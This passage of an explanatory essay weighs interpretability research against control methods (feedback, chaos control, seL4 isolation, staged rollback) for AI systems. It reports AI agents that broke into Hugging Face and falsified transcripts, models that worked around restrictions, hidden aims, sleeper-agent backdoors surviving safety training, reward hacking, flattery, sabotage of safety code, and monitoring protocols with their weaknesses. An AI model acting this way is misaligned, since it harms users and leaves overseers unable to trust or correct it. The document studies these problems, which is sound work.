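The diagram describes the replacement model, so the team tested it on the original. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model output other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it output something that wasn't a capital. They then replaced the Texas features with California features, found using a prompt about Oakland, and the model output "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the two-step route, because the explanation predicted an answer that the model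 would not otherwise have given.

In another case, the model wrote a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the next line. That line ended in "rabbit", and suppressing these features changed the ending. The team found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined.

The researchers estimated that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes. They wrote that even in these cases, the findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The replacement model doesn't match the original exactly, so each diagram includes correction terms that nobody can interpret. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given. Attention is the part of a transformer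 that moves information from one word to another, so a diagram can show what the model did with the information about Dallas, but not why attention moved it to where it was needed.

Nobody knows how many of the other three quarters have a simple explanation that the method missed. The theorems on finding circuits don't help here, because they concern worst-case networks.

### Were the neurons readable all along?

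In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had gone wrong at the start. He writes that the famous examples of superposition were mistakes, including one that he and Chris Olah had found. The neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape shared by both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later design improvements but the same size and data. He could easily interpret 99 to 100% of the neurons in the new version's last layer, although he and his colleagues had found almost none they could interpret in the original's.

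For language models, he reports preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, whose weights anyone can download. A neuron's output can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and he counts these as two "poles". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023 a project he had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable. The two sets of results come from different models and tests, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress.

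Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixtures arose one sensible step at a time. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call these inputs unrelated.

The 90% depends heavily on what counts as one job, as Cammarata says. A neuron for the Titanic also fires weakly for other voyages and for steam engines, which could count as three jobs or one, depending on how strict the judge is. He describes the essay as a working hypothesis and warns against taking its single score too seriously.

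Other researchers were less impressed. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people can explain less than 0.01% of what happens inside the leading models. Nanda, who now works at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but thought it did little to change the overall picture. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, because people could know what most of a network's parts represent and still be able to explain almost none of what happens inside it.

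Arora, Wu and colleagues had published evidence in favour of neurons before Cammarata did. In January 2026, their paper *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reported that a circuit needs no more neurons than learned features, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a grammar task. By contrast, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that for AlexNet, an image network from 2012, certain combinations of neurons gave explanations that were more complete and easier to understand than those from individual neurons. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so this result may fit Cammarata's claim that newer designs are cleaner.

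In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in an Anthropic fellowship programme, took a different approach to the same question. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* examines what a neuron adds to the network's output as well as what makes it fire. They read the neuron's contribution with the J-lens, a tool that estimates which words a signal inside the network will make more likely. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the J-lens averages over many places in many texts, some of them very noisy, and describe an improved version. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model, fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Those inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron adds the word "John".

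Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports Cammarata, though it measures something different, because a neuron could add one concept in one case and an unrelated concept in another without ever adding both at once. They also found that the model usually gets a fact wrong only after many neurons have been changed, although most of the neurons involved represent something related to the fact.

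Superposition may still occur elsewhere in the network. Transformers have a residual stream, a shared list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. It has fewer numbers than the network has neurons, and Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects concepts to be compressed there but not in the neurons. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, doubts that a pattern of numbers inside a network has a fixed meaning. He found one pattern that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was added to the model's internal values. Such patterns may be rare, since Hewitt searched for this one on purpose, but his result means that a label that is right at one strength may be wrong at another.

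### Too many clear parts

Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also measured how many neurons matter at a time in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model in which a router sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons called experts. Keeping the strongest 7.8% of these neurons' outputs at each token and setting the rest to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%.

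The pseudonymous researchers inneratom-ai (2026) repeated this test on 23 models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowing each the same 2.9% rise. Larger models needed more neurons per token but a smaller share of their total. Google's smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons per token (37.9%), and the largest needed about 286,000 (21.5%).

If every one of those 286,000 neurons had a clear job, the parts would no longer be unlabelled, but the full explanation of a single token would still be a list of 286,000 contributions, which nobody can take in. The enormous spam filter had the same problem, although each word's score was plain. Many tokens may have a short summary, as "Austin" did, but giving every neuron a clear job doesn't guarantee one.

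### Do explanations predict anything?

Amodei argued in 2025 that developers can't meaningfully predict harmful behaviour, or rule it out, because they don't understand a model's mechanisms. If he is right, good explanations of those mechanisms should improve predictions of how the model will behave on inputs that nobody has tried.

A written description can predict much of what a single neuron does. Tigges and colleagues gave a second language model only a description of a neuron, and it could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text rarely contains what a given neuron responds to. In a harder test, the second model had to guess the neuron's strong outputs token by token. Using these guesses in place of the real outputs undid 73% of the reversible damage from removing the neuron. The descriptions were also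 good enough for writing new passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text. Some neurons responded to several unrelated things, such as one that normally fires for Colorado but occasionally fires for tornadoes.

An operator, however, wants to predict replies, and for that there are stronger alternatives to understanding the network. A developer who wants to detect harmful requests can collect labelled examples and train a simple classifier on the network's internal numbers, without knowing what any of them represent. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested such classifiers on 113 datasets against ones built from learned features, and the features gave no consistent advantage. The podcast Latent Space reports that features sometimes do worse in commercial use too, for instance at detecting false statements and personal data. In the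 second part of Shone and Dunlap's work, neurons chosen for what they appear to represent detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than trained classifiers.

The neurons needed no labelled examples, which matters because people can't label examples of a fault they haven't thought of. To test whether such faults can be found, researchers plant one in a model and ask others to look for it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known errors in the software that scores answers during training, and to hide this aim. They then asked four teams what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the hidden aim, and the team that could only talk to it did not. The successful teams studied the model's features, but they also searched the training data and questioned the model, so their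 success can't be credited to interpretability alone.

Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a model before and after further training, which helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in that training. They also examined models that developers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. In most of them, the knowledge appeared to be hidden rather than removed, even though the models do badly on tests of it. Tests of behaviour can miss facts like this, which is probably the best practical argument for examining a model's internals.

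So far, people rarely look inside a network when something has gone badly wrong. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The outside investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written, and found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated. Henry, in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026), notes that the investigators never mentioned interpretability in their 91-page report and couldn't run the main model involved. Interpretability tools might not have helped much. Henry quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, who wrote in December 2025 that most techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as those of agents that reason at length in complicated settings.

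Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its aims. For years it mainly pursued a complete account of how networks work. In December 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* announced a shift towards work that could improve safety within 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so what they write is becoming less informative. The shift suggests that the team does not expect a complete account soon enough to wait for it.

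### Reading a program without its source

Interpretability researchers have long compared their work to reverse engineering, in which an analyst works out what a program does without its source code. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic made the comparison in 2021, in a passage quoted by testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. A programmer might write:

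```
if (age < 18) refuse();
```

A compiler turns this line into machine instructions along these lines:

```
cmp   [rbp-4], 17
jg    0x401152
call  0x401136
```

The machine instructions compare a stored number with 17, skip ahead if it is greater, and otherwise run the code at a certain address. The names "age" and "refuse" are gone. Like a researcher with a network's weights, the analyst has the complete mechanism but has to guess what it is for. A program that compares a number with 17 just after asking for a date of birth is probably checking someone's age.

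The analyst is looking for decisions that somebody once made and wrote down. The age limit was one, and most of the program consists of similar decisions. The analyst can also check the result very strictly. Fans of the 1996 video game Super Mario 64 reconstructed source code that compiles into exactly the same bytes as the original, so their version certainly does what the game does, although they had to invent many of the names.

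A network has no earlier text to recover, because nobody wrote down the five circles or the step from Texas to Austin before training produced them. Researchers can still be right or wrong about such a mechanism, as the disputes over the shuffling networks showed, but they can't know in advance that a short description exists. They also have no test as strict as matching bytes. The closest equivalent is to replace part of the network with their explanation and measure how much worse it performs, as Tigges's team did when they recovered 73%.

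In other respects, the network is easier to study than a compiled program. Changing one instruction in a program often crashes it, and the crash may reveal little about what the instruction was for. A researcher can weaken one neuron slightly, or remove nine tenths of the expert neurons' outputs, and the network still works, only slightly worse. Researchers can therefore run millions of small experiments and have other AI models do much of the work, as Goodfire did to describe the network's neurons.

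## Does unpredictable mean uncontrollable?

Researchers can't yet explain most of what a large network does, but people often control things they can neither explain nor forecast. For example, most people can learn to balance a broom upright on an open hand by repeatedly watching which way it leans and moving the hand in that direction. Engineers call this feedback, which means repeatedly measuring the state, comparing it with the desired state, and correcting the difference.

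Feedback has to be fast enough. The lean of a 1.2-metre broom doubles in about a fifth of a second, which is roughly how long a person takes to react. A stick as short as one arm of Harvard's double pendulum is much harder to balance, because its lean grows more than fourfold in that time. A motor that makes a hundred corrections a second can balance the short stick more easily, because the lean grows by only 8% between corrections.

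A controller also needs far less information at the start than a forecaster does. Forecasting the double pendulum's chaotic minute would require the starting angle to about 195 decimal places, or 650 binary digits. Control theorists proved in the early 2000s that a controller cancelling errors that grow at a rate λ needs at least λ/ln 2 binary digits of new measurements per second. If the errors grow as fast as they do in the forecast, at λ = 7.5 per second, that is about 11 digits per second. This also adds up to 650 digits over a minute, but the controller can collect them as the errors grow and become easier to measure. By the time a difference in the hundredth decimal place of the starting angle matters, it has grown large enough for an ordinary sensor to detect.

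### A pendulum that stands on its head

It is even possible to stabilise an unstable system without measuring anything. If the pivot of a pendulum vibrates up and down fast enough, the pendulum can stand upright above it. The physicist Pyotr Kapitza explained why in 1951. Krondorfer, Kainz and colleagues (2025), in *Kapitza's Pendulum as a Classical Prelude to Floquet-Magnus Theory*, derive the condition for small, fast vibrations:

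A²ω² > 2gL.

Here A is how far the pivot moves to either side of its middle position, L is the length of the pendulum, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and ω is 2π times the number of vibrations per second. In their example, the pendulum is 1 metre long and the pivot moves 5 millimetres each way, about 159 times a second, so ω is 1,000. The left side is 25 and the right side is 19.6, so the pendulum stands. At 140 vibrations a second, the left side would be 19.3 and the pendulum would fall.

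The vibration pushes a leaning pendulum towards upright half the time and away from it the other half. It also makes the lean wobble slightly, and the lean is greatest when the push is towards upright. That push has more leverage than the opposite one, so over a full cycle the pendulum moves back towards the vertical. After a gentle nudge, the pendulum in the example sways from side to side about once every 3.8 seconds.

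The motor needs no information about the pendulum's angle. In 1993 David Acheson and Tom Mullin kept double and triple pendulums upright in the same way. The vibration keeps the pendulum out of chaotic motion only as long as nobody knocks it too hard, and it doesn't make that motion easier to forecast.

### Holding a chaotic system still

*Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) showed how to control a system that is already moving chaotically. Such a system keeps passing close to motions that would repeat forever, but it never stays with one because they are all unstable. The operator picks a repeating motion, waits until the system comes near it, and holds the system there with tiny adjustments.

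Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues (2000), in *The control of chaos*, illustrate the method with the logistic map. Suppose the operator can adjust the number r in

next x = r·x(1−x),

and r is normally 3.9, which makes the sequence chaotic. One value of x would repeat forever: 1 − 1/r, or 0.7436. Near that value, each step multiplies any deviation by 2 − r, which is −1.9. If x is 0.001 too high, it will be 0.0019 too low after one step and 0.0036 too high after two. Within about ten steps, the deviation is as large as the whole motion.

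Changing r by a small amount Δr for one step changes the next x by x(1−x)Δr, or about 0.1907Δr. To cancel a deviation d, the operator needs

−1.9d + 0.1907Δr = 0, so Δr ≈ 10d.

For a deviation of 0.001, the operator raises r from 3.9 to about 3.91 for one step. The next x is then 0.743581, which is too low by only 0.000009. The cancellation isn't perfect because the factor of −1.9 is exact only for infinitely small deviations. The next correction lowers r by less than 0.0001.

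The operator needs to forecast only one step ahead. If each measurement of x is off by up to 0.0001, each correction will miss by up to about 0.0002, but these errors don't build up because every step starts with a new measurement.

The drawback is that the operator has to wait. If r may change by at most 0.01, the operator can act only when x comes within 0.001 of the target. That would take about 440 steps on average if x visited every part of its range equally often, which is only roughly true. If r may change by only a tenth as much, the wait is about ten times as long. Random disturbances can also knock x too far from the target to control, and the operator then has to wait for it to come back. Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) found a way to shorten the wait by using the system's sensitivity to steer it quickly towards the target.

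Ott and his co-authors considered chaos a possible advantage. Small adjustments to a system with a stable rhythm change that rhythm only slightly. A chaotic system passes near many different rhythms, so an operator can choose among them and switch from one to another without rebuilding the system. The method doesn't require equations, because the operator can estimate the target and the two numbers in the correction from past measurements. Boccaletti and colleagues describe experiments that applied this and related methods to a magnetic ribbon, lasers, chemical reactions and a rabbit's heart. In 2000 they still considered it an open question how to control patterns spread out in space, such as those in turbulent fluids.

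### The pinball dispute

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) argued that chaos limits the skill of any intelligence. His simplified table has three round bumpers, each 2 cm in radius and at least 5 cm from the next. A small error in the ball's path changes where it strikes a bumper and so the direction it leaves in, and the error widens on the way to the next bumper. Each bounce multiplies the error by at least 5, which is twice the 5 cm gap divided by the 2 cm radius. After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom has grown to 2.4 cm, enough to determine whether the ball hits the next bumper.

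The calculation is sound, but Heninger also concluded that players who can't predict the ball can't plan a strategy that makes them "perform consistently well". Critics replied that good players do exactly that. Heninger himself describes how professionals catch the ball on a flipper and then aim for a ramp that scores points and brings the ball back. Each catch removes the error from the previous shot. A player who can place the ball to within a millimetre could forecast only about two bounces off the bumpers, but the ramp shot doesn't require any bounces. In Heninger's simplified game, nobody can touch the ball after launching it, so the game has no feedback.

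His limit does apply to plans that nobody can correct along the way. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) mentions stories in which an AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, and so starts a chain of events that ends in disaster. No intelligence could work out such a chain in advance if it passed through chaotic systems. But an AI that could watch what happened and act again would not need to predict the whole chain. The same page notes that people can partly control the weather, for instance by seeding clouds, if they adjust their actions daily.

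### How engineers control programs they can't predict

Engineers can limit what a program is able to do, even though it has no small deviations to correct. The strongest guarantees come from mathematical proof. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that the C code of an operating system kernel called seL4 always follows its specification. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the machine and shares it among the other programs. The proof covers every possible input and rules out crashes and endless loops inside the kernel. It took roughly 20 person-years for only about 8,700 lines of code.

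The team succeeded partly because they wrote the kernel so that it could be proved correct. They avoided language features that are hard to reason about. They also kept interruptions switched off nearly all the time, so they didn't have to consider the enormous number of ways two sequences of steps can interleave. The proof assumes the hardware works as its designers describe. In 2018 researchers revealed that many processors could leak secrets through the timing of their operations, which the original proof did not address.

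The proof doesn't require knowing what the other programs on the machine will do. Later proofs showed that, if the system is set up correctly, the kernel stops a program from changing memory it has no permission to change, whatever instructions the program contains. In a US military research project, engineers put seL4 on an unmanned Boeing helicopter and gave professional attackers control of one of the less important programs on board. The attackers could crash that program but couldn't reach the flight controls.

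Two database safeguards also work without a forecast. If each transaction follows the rule when it runs alone, serialisable transactions ensure that the hospital always has a doctor on call, though nobody knows in advance which one. A limit on retries only stops them from multiplying the load. Some requests may still fail, but the queue can drain.

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small share of users first and rolls back to the old version if problems appear. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike instead sent a faulty file to its customers' Windows machines all at once, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines couldn't stay running long enough to receive the correction, so people had to repair them by hand. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of those machines first and waited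 for the results, the fault would have crashed about 85,000.

Staging limits the damage from faults that appear early, and rollback restores a version whose behaviour people know. Neither shows that the new version is correct. A staged release would probably not have caught Microsoft's fault, which sat in the email service from July until an unusual combination of loads exposed it in November.

### What carries over to neural networks

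An isolating kernel works as well around a neural network as around any other program, because its guarantee doesn't depend on what the program computes. If a machine has no connection to the bank's payment system, no reply from a chatbot running on it can move money. However, the guarantee is only as useful as the list of things the model must not access, and an agent needs access to some things to be useful.

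Developers can also filter what users ask a model and what it replies. In 2025 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested such filters on a set of automatically generated jailbreaks and found that they cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The filters also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. The improvement is large, but it was measured on one set of attacks and doesn't guarantee a limit on what a new attack might achieve.

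Rollback works unusually well, because a company that keeps the old weights can restore the old model exactly. OpenAI did this in April 2025, a few days after an update made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. The company's usual tests and a trial with a small share of users had both looked good. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. The trial missed the problem because it measured how much people liked the replies, and people like flattery. But nobody can recall weights that other people have downloaded, or undo what an agent has already done.

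Finally, developers can inspect and retrain a network. They can measure every number inside it and change any of them, while pinball players and weather forecasters have no such access to the machine or the atmosphere. People disagree sharply about how much control this gives developers.

### Easy to control, or impossible?

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue in *AI is easy to control* (2023) that future AI has only about a 1% chance of causing human extinction. They compare training an AI with raising a child. Parents can't see or edit the connections in a child's brain, so they can only reward, punish and set an example, yet most children turn out reasonably well. AI models are "white boxes", meaning that developers can see and adjust every connection. Developers can also wipe a model's memory and repeat an experiment as often as they like. Belrose and Pope add that if an AI were secretly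 planning murder, training would tend to remove the plan and use that part of the network for something more useful.

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, accepts that developers can see and change every weight, but points out that they may need decades to explain why a model wrote "apple" and not "banana". *quick takes on ai is easy to control* also objects that there is a "huge gap" between having the weights and understanding them. These objections are weaker than they may seem, because training has always worked without that understanding. Likewise, an operator can control the logistic map using two measured numbers, without a theory of chaos.

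The claim about secret plans is more doubtful. Training changes weights to reduce errors on the examples it uses. If a hidden tendency never affects those examples, training has no error to correct, and the tendency disappears only if other changes happen to overwrite it. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to misbehave when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Because the researchers planted the tendency, the experiment doesn't show that one would arise by accident.

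Byrnes also argues that the case depends on future AI resembling today's language models. If a model kept learning while in use, reading the morning newspaper would change its weights, and developers would have run yesterday's tests on a slightly different model. Defenders of the essay reply that developers could let the model learn for a while during the tests. That would help, but they couldn't test the effect of everything the model might later read. Byrnes thinks an AI takeover would be likely even if the technical problem were easy, because some people wouldn't bother to use the solution.

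In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) takes the opposite position, that nobody can fully control advanced AI. One of his arguments is that a perfectly obedient machine can't follow an order to disobey, because following it would mean disobeying. This proves that no machine can carry out every order, but it gives little reason to worry, since people can avoid giving that one. He also relies on limits of proof and prediction, including undecidability, but these concern guarantees for every possible system, not for the particular one a developer builds.

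His better argument is that "Safer AI", which he thinks is the most anyone can hope for, isn't safe enough when a failure could end humanity. If the chance of an irreversible disaster is one in a million each day, the chance over a century is about 3.6%. At one in ten thousand a day, it is about 97%. Feedback can't help after a failure from which nobody recovers. Butler and Finelli also showed, for aircraft software, that testers can't establish such low rates by waiting for failures.

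The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Belrose and Pope's 1% figure means they accept that control might fail, but they call control easy because most outcomes would be good. Yampolskiy would call the same figure a failure, and so would an aviation regulator. The two sides disagree about how likely a disaster is, and no theorem about control in general can settle that.

### Feedback on the wrong quantity

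A controller needs a target it can measure. For the logistic map, the target is 0.7436. No instrument measures whether a model's reply is honest or wise, so developers train models on substitutes, such as user ratings or test scores.

Feedback improves the quantity being measured, which may not be the result people want. A thermostat mounted above a radiator keeps the air there at 20 degrees but may leave the rest of the room cold. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game by trying to score points, which players can do by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It scored on average 20% more than human players without ever finishing the race.

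The designers could see the problem at once because the purpose of a race is obvious. Recognizing the flattery took several days and many users. If a model's advice were wrong in ways that only an expert would notice, or that mattered only years later, people might keep rewarding it, and more feedback would then make the problem worse.

### Training one habit and changing others

A second difficulty with retraining is that a narrow correction may have broad effects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. They then asked the model eight selected questions unrelated to code, and classed about 20% of its answers as misaligned. Some praised dictators or suggested that AI should rule over humans. On a broader set of questions, the figure was about 6%. The original model gave almost no such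 answers. A later version of the study reported about 50% for GPT-4.1, a newer model.

The insecure code alone can't explain this. Training on nearly the same code had hardly any effect on other answers when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would write such code unasked. Also in 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions for extreme sports, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights.

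These researchers chose harmful examples on purpose, but in November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect in training that resembled the company's own. A model that had learned to cheat on programming tests also misbehaved in other ways. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time.

A patch to ordinary software can also break a distant part of the program. But the programmer can usually trace the connection afterwards, and can often design the parts to share as little as possible. A network's weights serve many purposes at once, so a developer can't retrain the code-writing part without changing the rest.

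The side effects have turned up in many models, though, and usually go in the same direction, so they aren't chaotic and developers can test for them. They also seem to be reversible. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore a model's behaviour. The team also found a pattern inside the network that became more active in the misaligned models and could serve as a warning. MacDiarmid's team tried a remedy that hardly anyone would have guessed from the calculations used in training. They told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%.

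### Systems that look for another way

If a vibrating pivot holds a pendulum upright today, it will do so tomorrow under the same conditions. The pendulum doesn't search for a way round the constraint. A goal-directed system chooses its actions by whether they are likely to bring about some result, so when one route is closed, it may try another. "Goal-directed" describes how the system behaves, whatever goes on inside it. Chess programs have behaved this way for decades, but they can act only on the board, while an AI agent with access to files and websites can act in many more ways.

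Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its models had sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping. A developer who sees a model do this could cut off its internet access, which would be a way to control the model before anyone can explain its behaviour. This would also make testing less realistic.

A safeguard is more likely to fail against a system that searches for ways around it. Suppose there are 1,000 possible ways past a restriction, and each has a one in a thousand chance of having been left open by mistake. A system that tries one at random will get through once in a thousand times, while a system that tries them all will get through 63% of the time. A failure rate measured on the first system therefore doesn't predict the failure rate for the second, even though the restriction is the same.

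A proof doesn't have this weakness, since it covers every input, including any that an attacker finds by searching. Computer security has always had to assume such an attacker. In 2023 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, made the same assumption about AI models. They had GPT-4 write programs, some with deliberately hidden faults, while a weaker model that they trusted picked out the most suspicious ones for people to check. Their best procedures caught many more of the faults than simpler checks did, and nobody had to predict what GPT-4 would write. The weaker model still has to detect that something is wrong, which will presumably get harder as the gap between the two models grows.

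Isolation can restrict an agent without first detecting a problem, but it can't ensure that the agent's permitted work is safe. A kernel such as seL4 can guarantee that an agent never changes a file it has no permission to change. If the agent's job is to rewrite a file, the kernel has to allow it, and seL4's proof doesn't cover whether the new version is safe to use.
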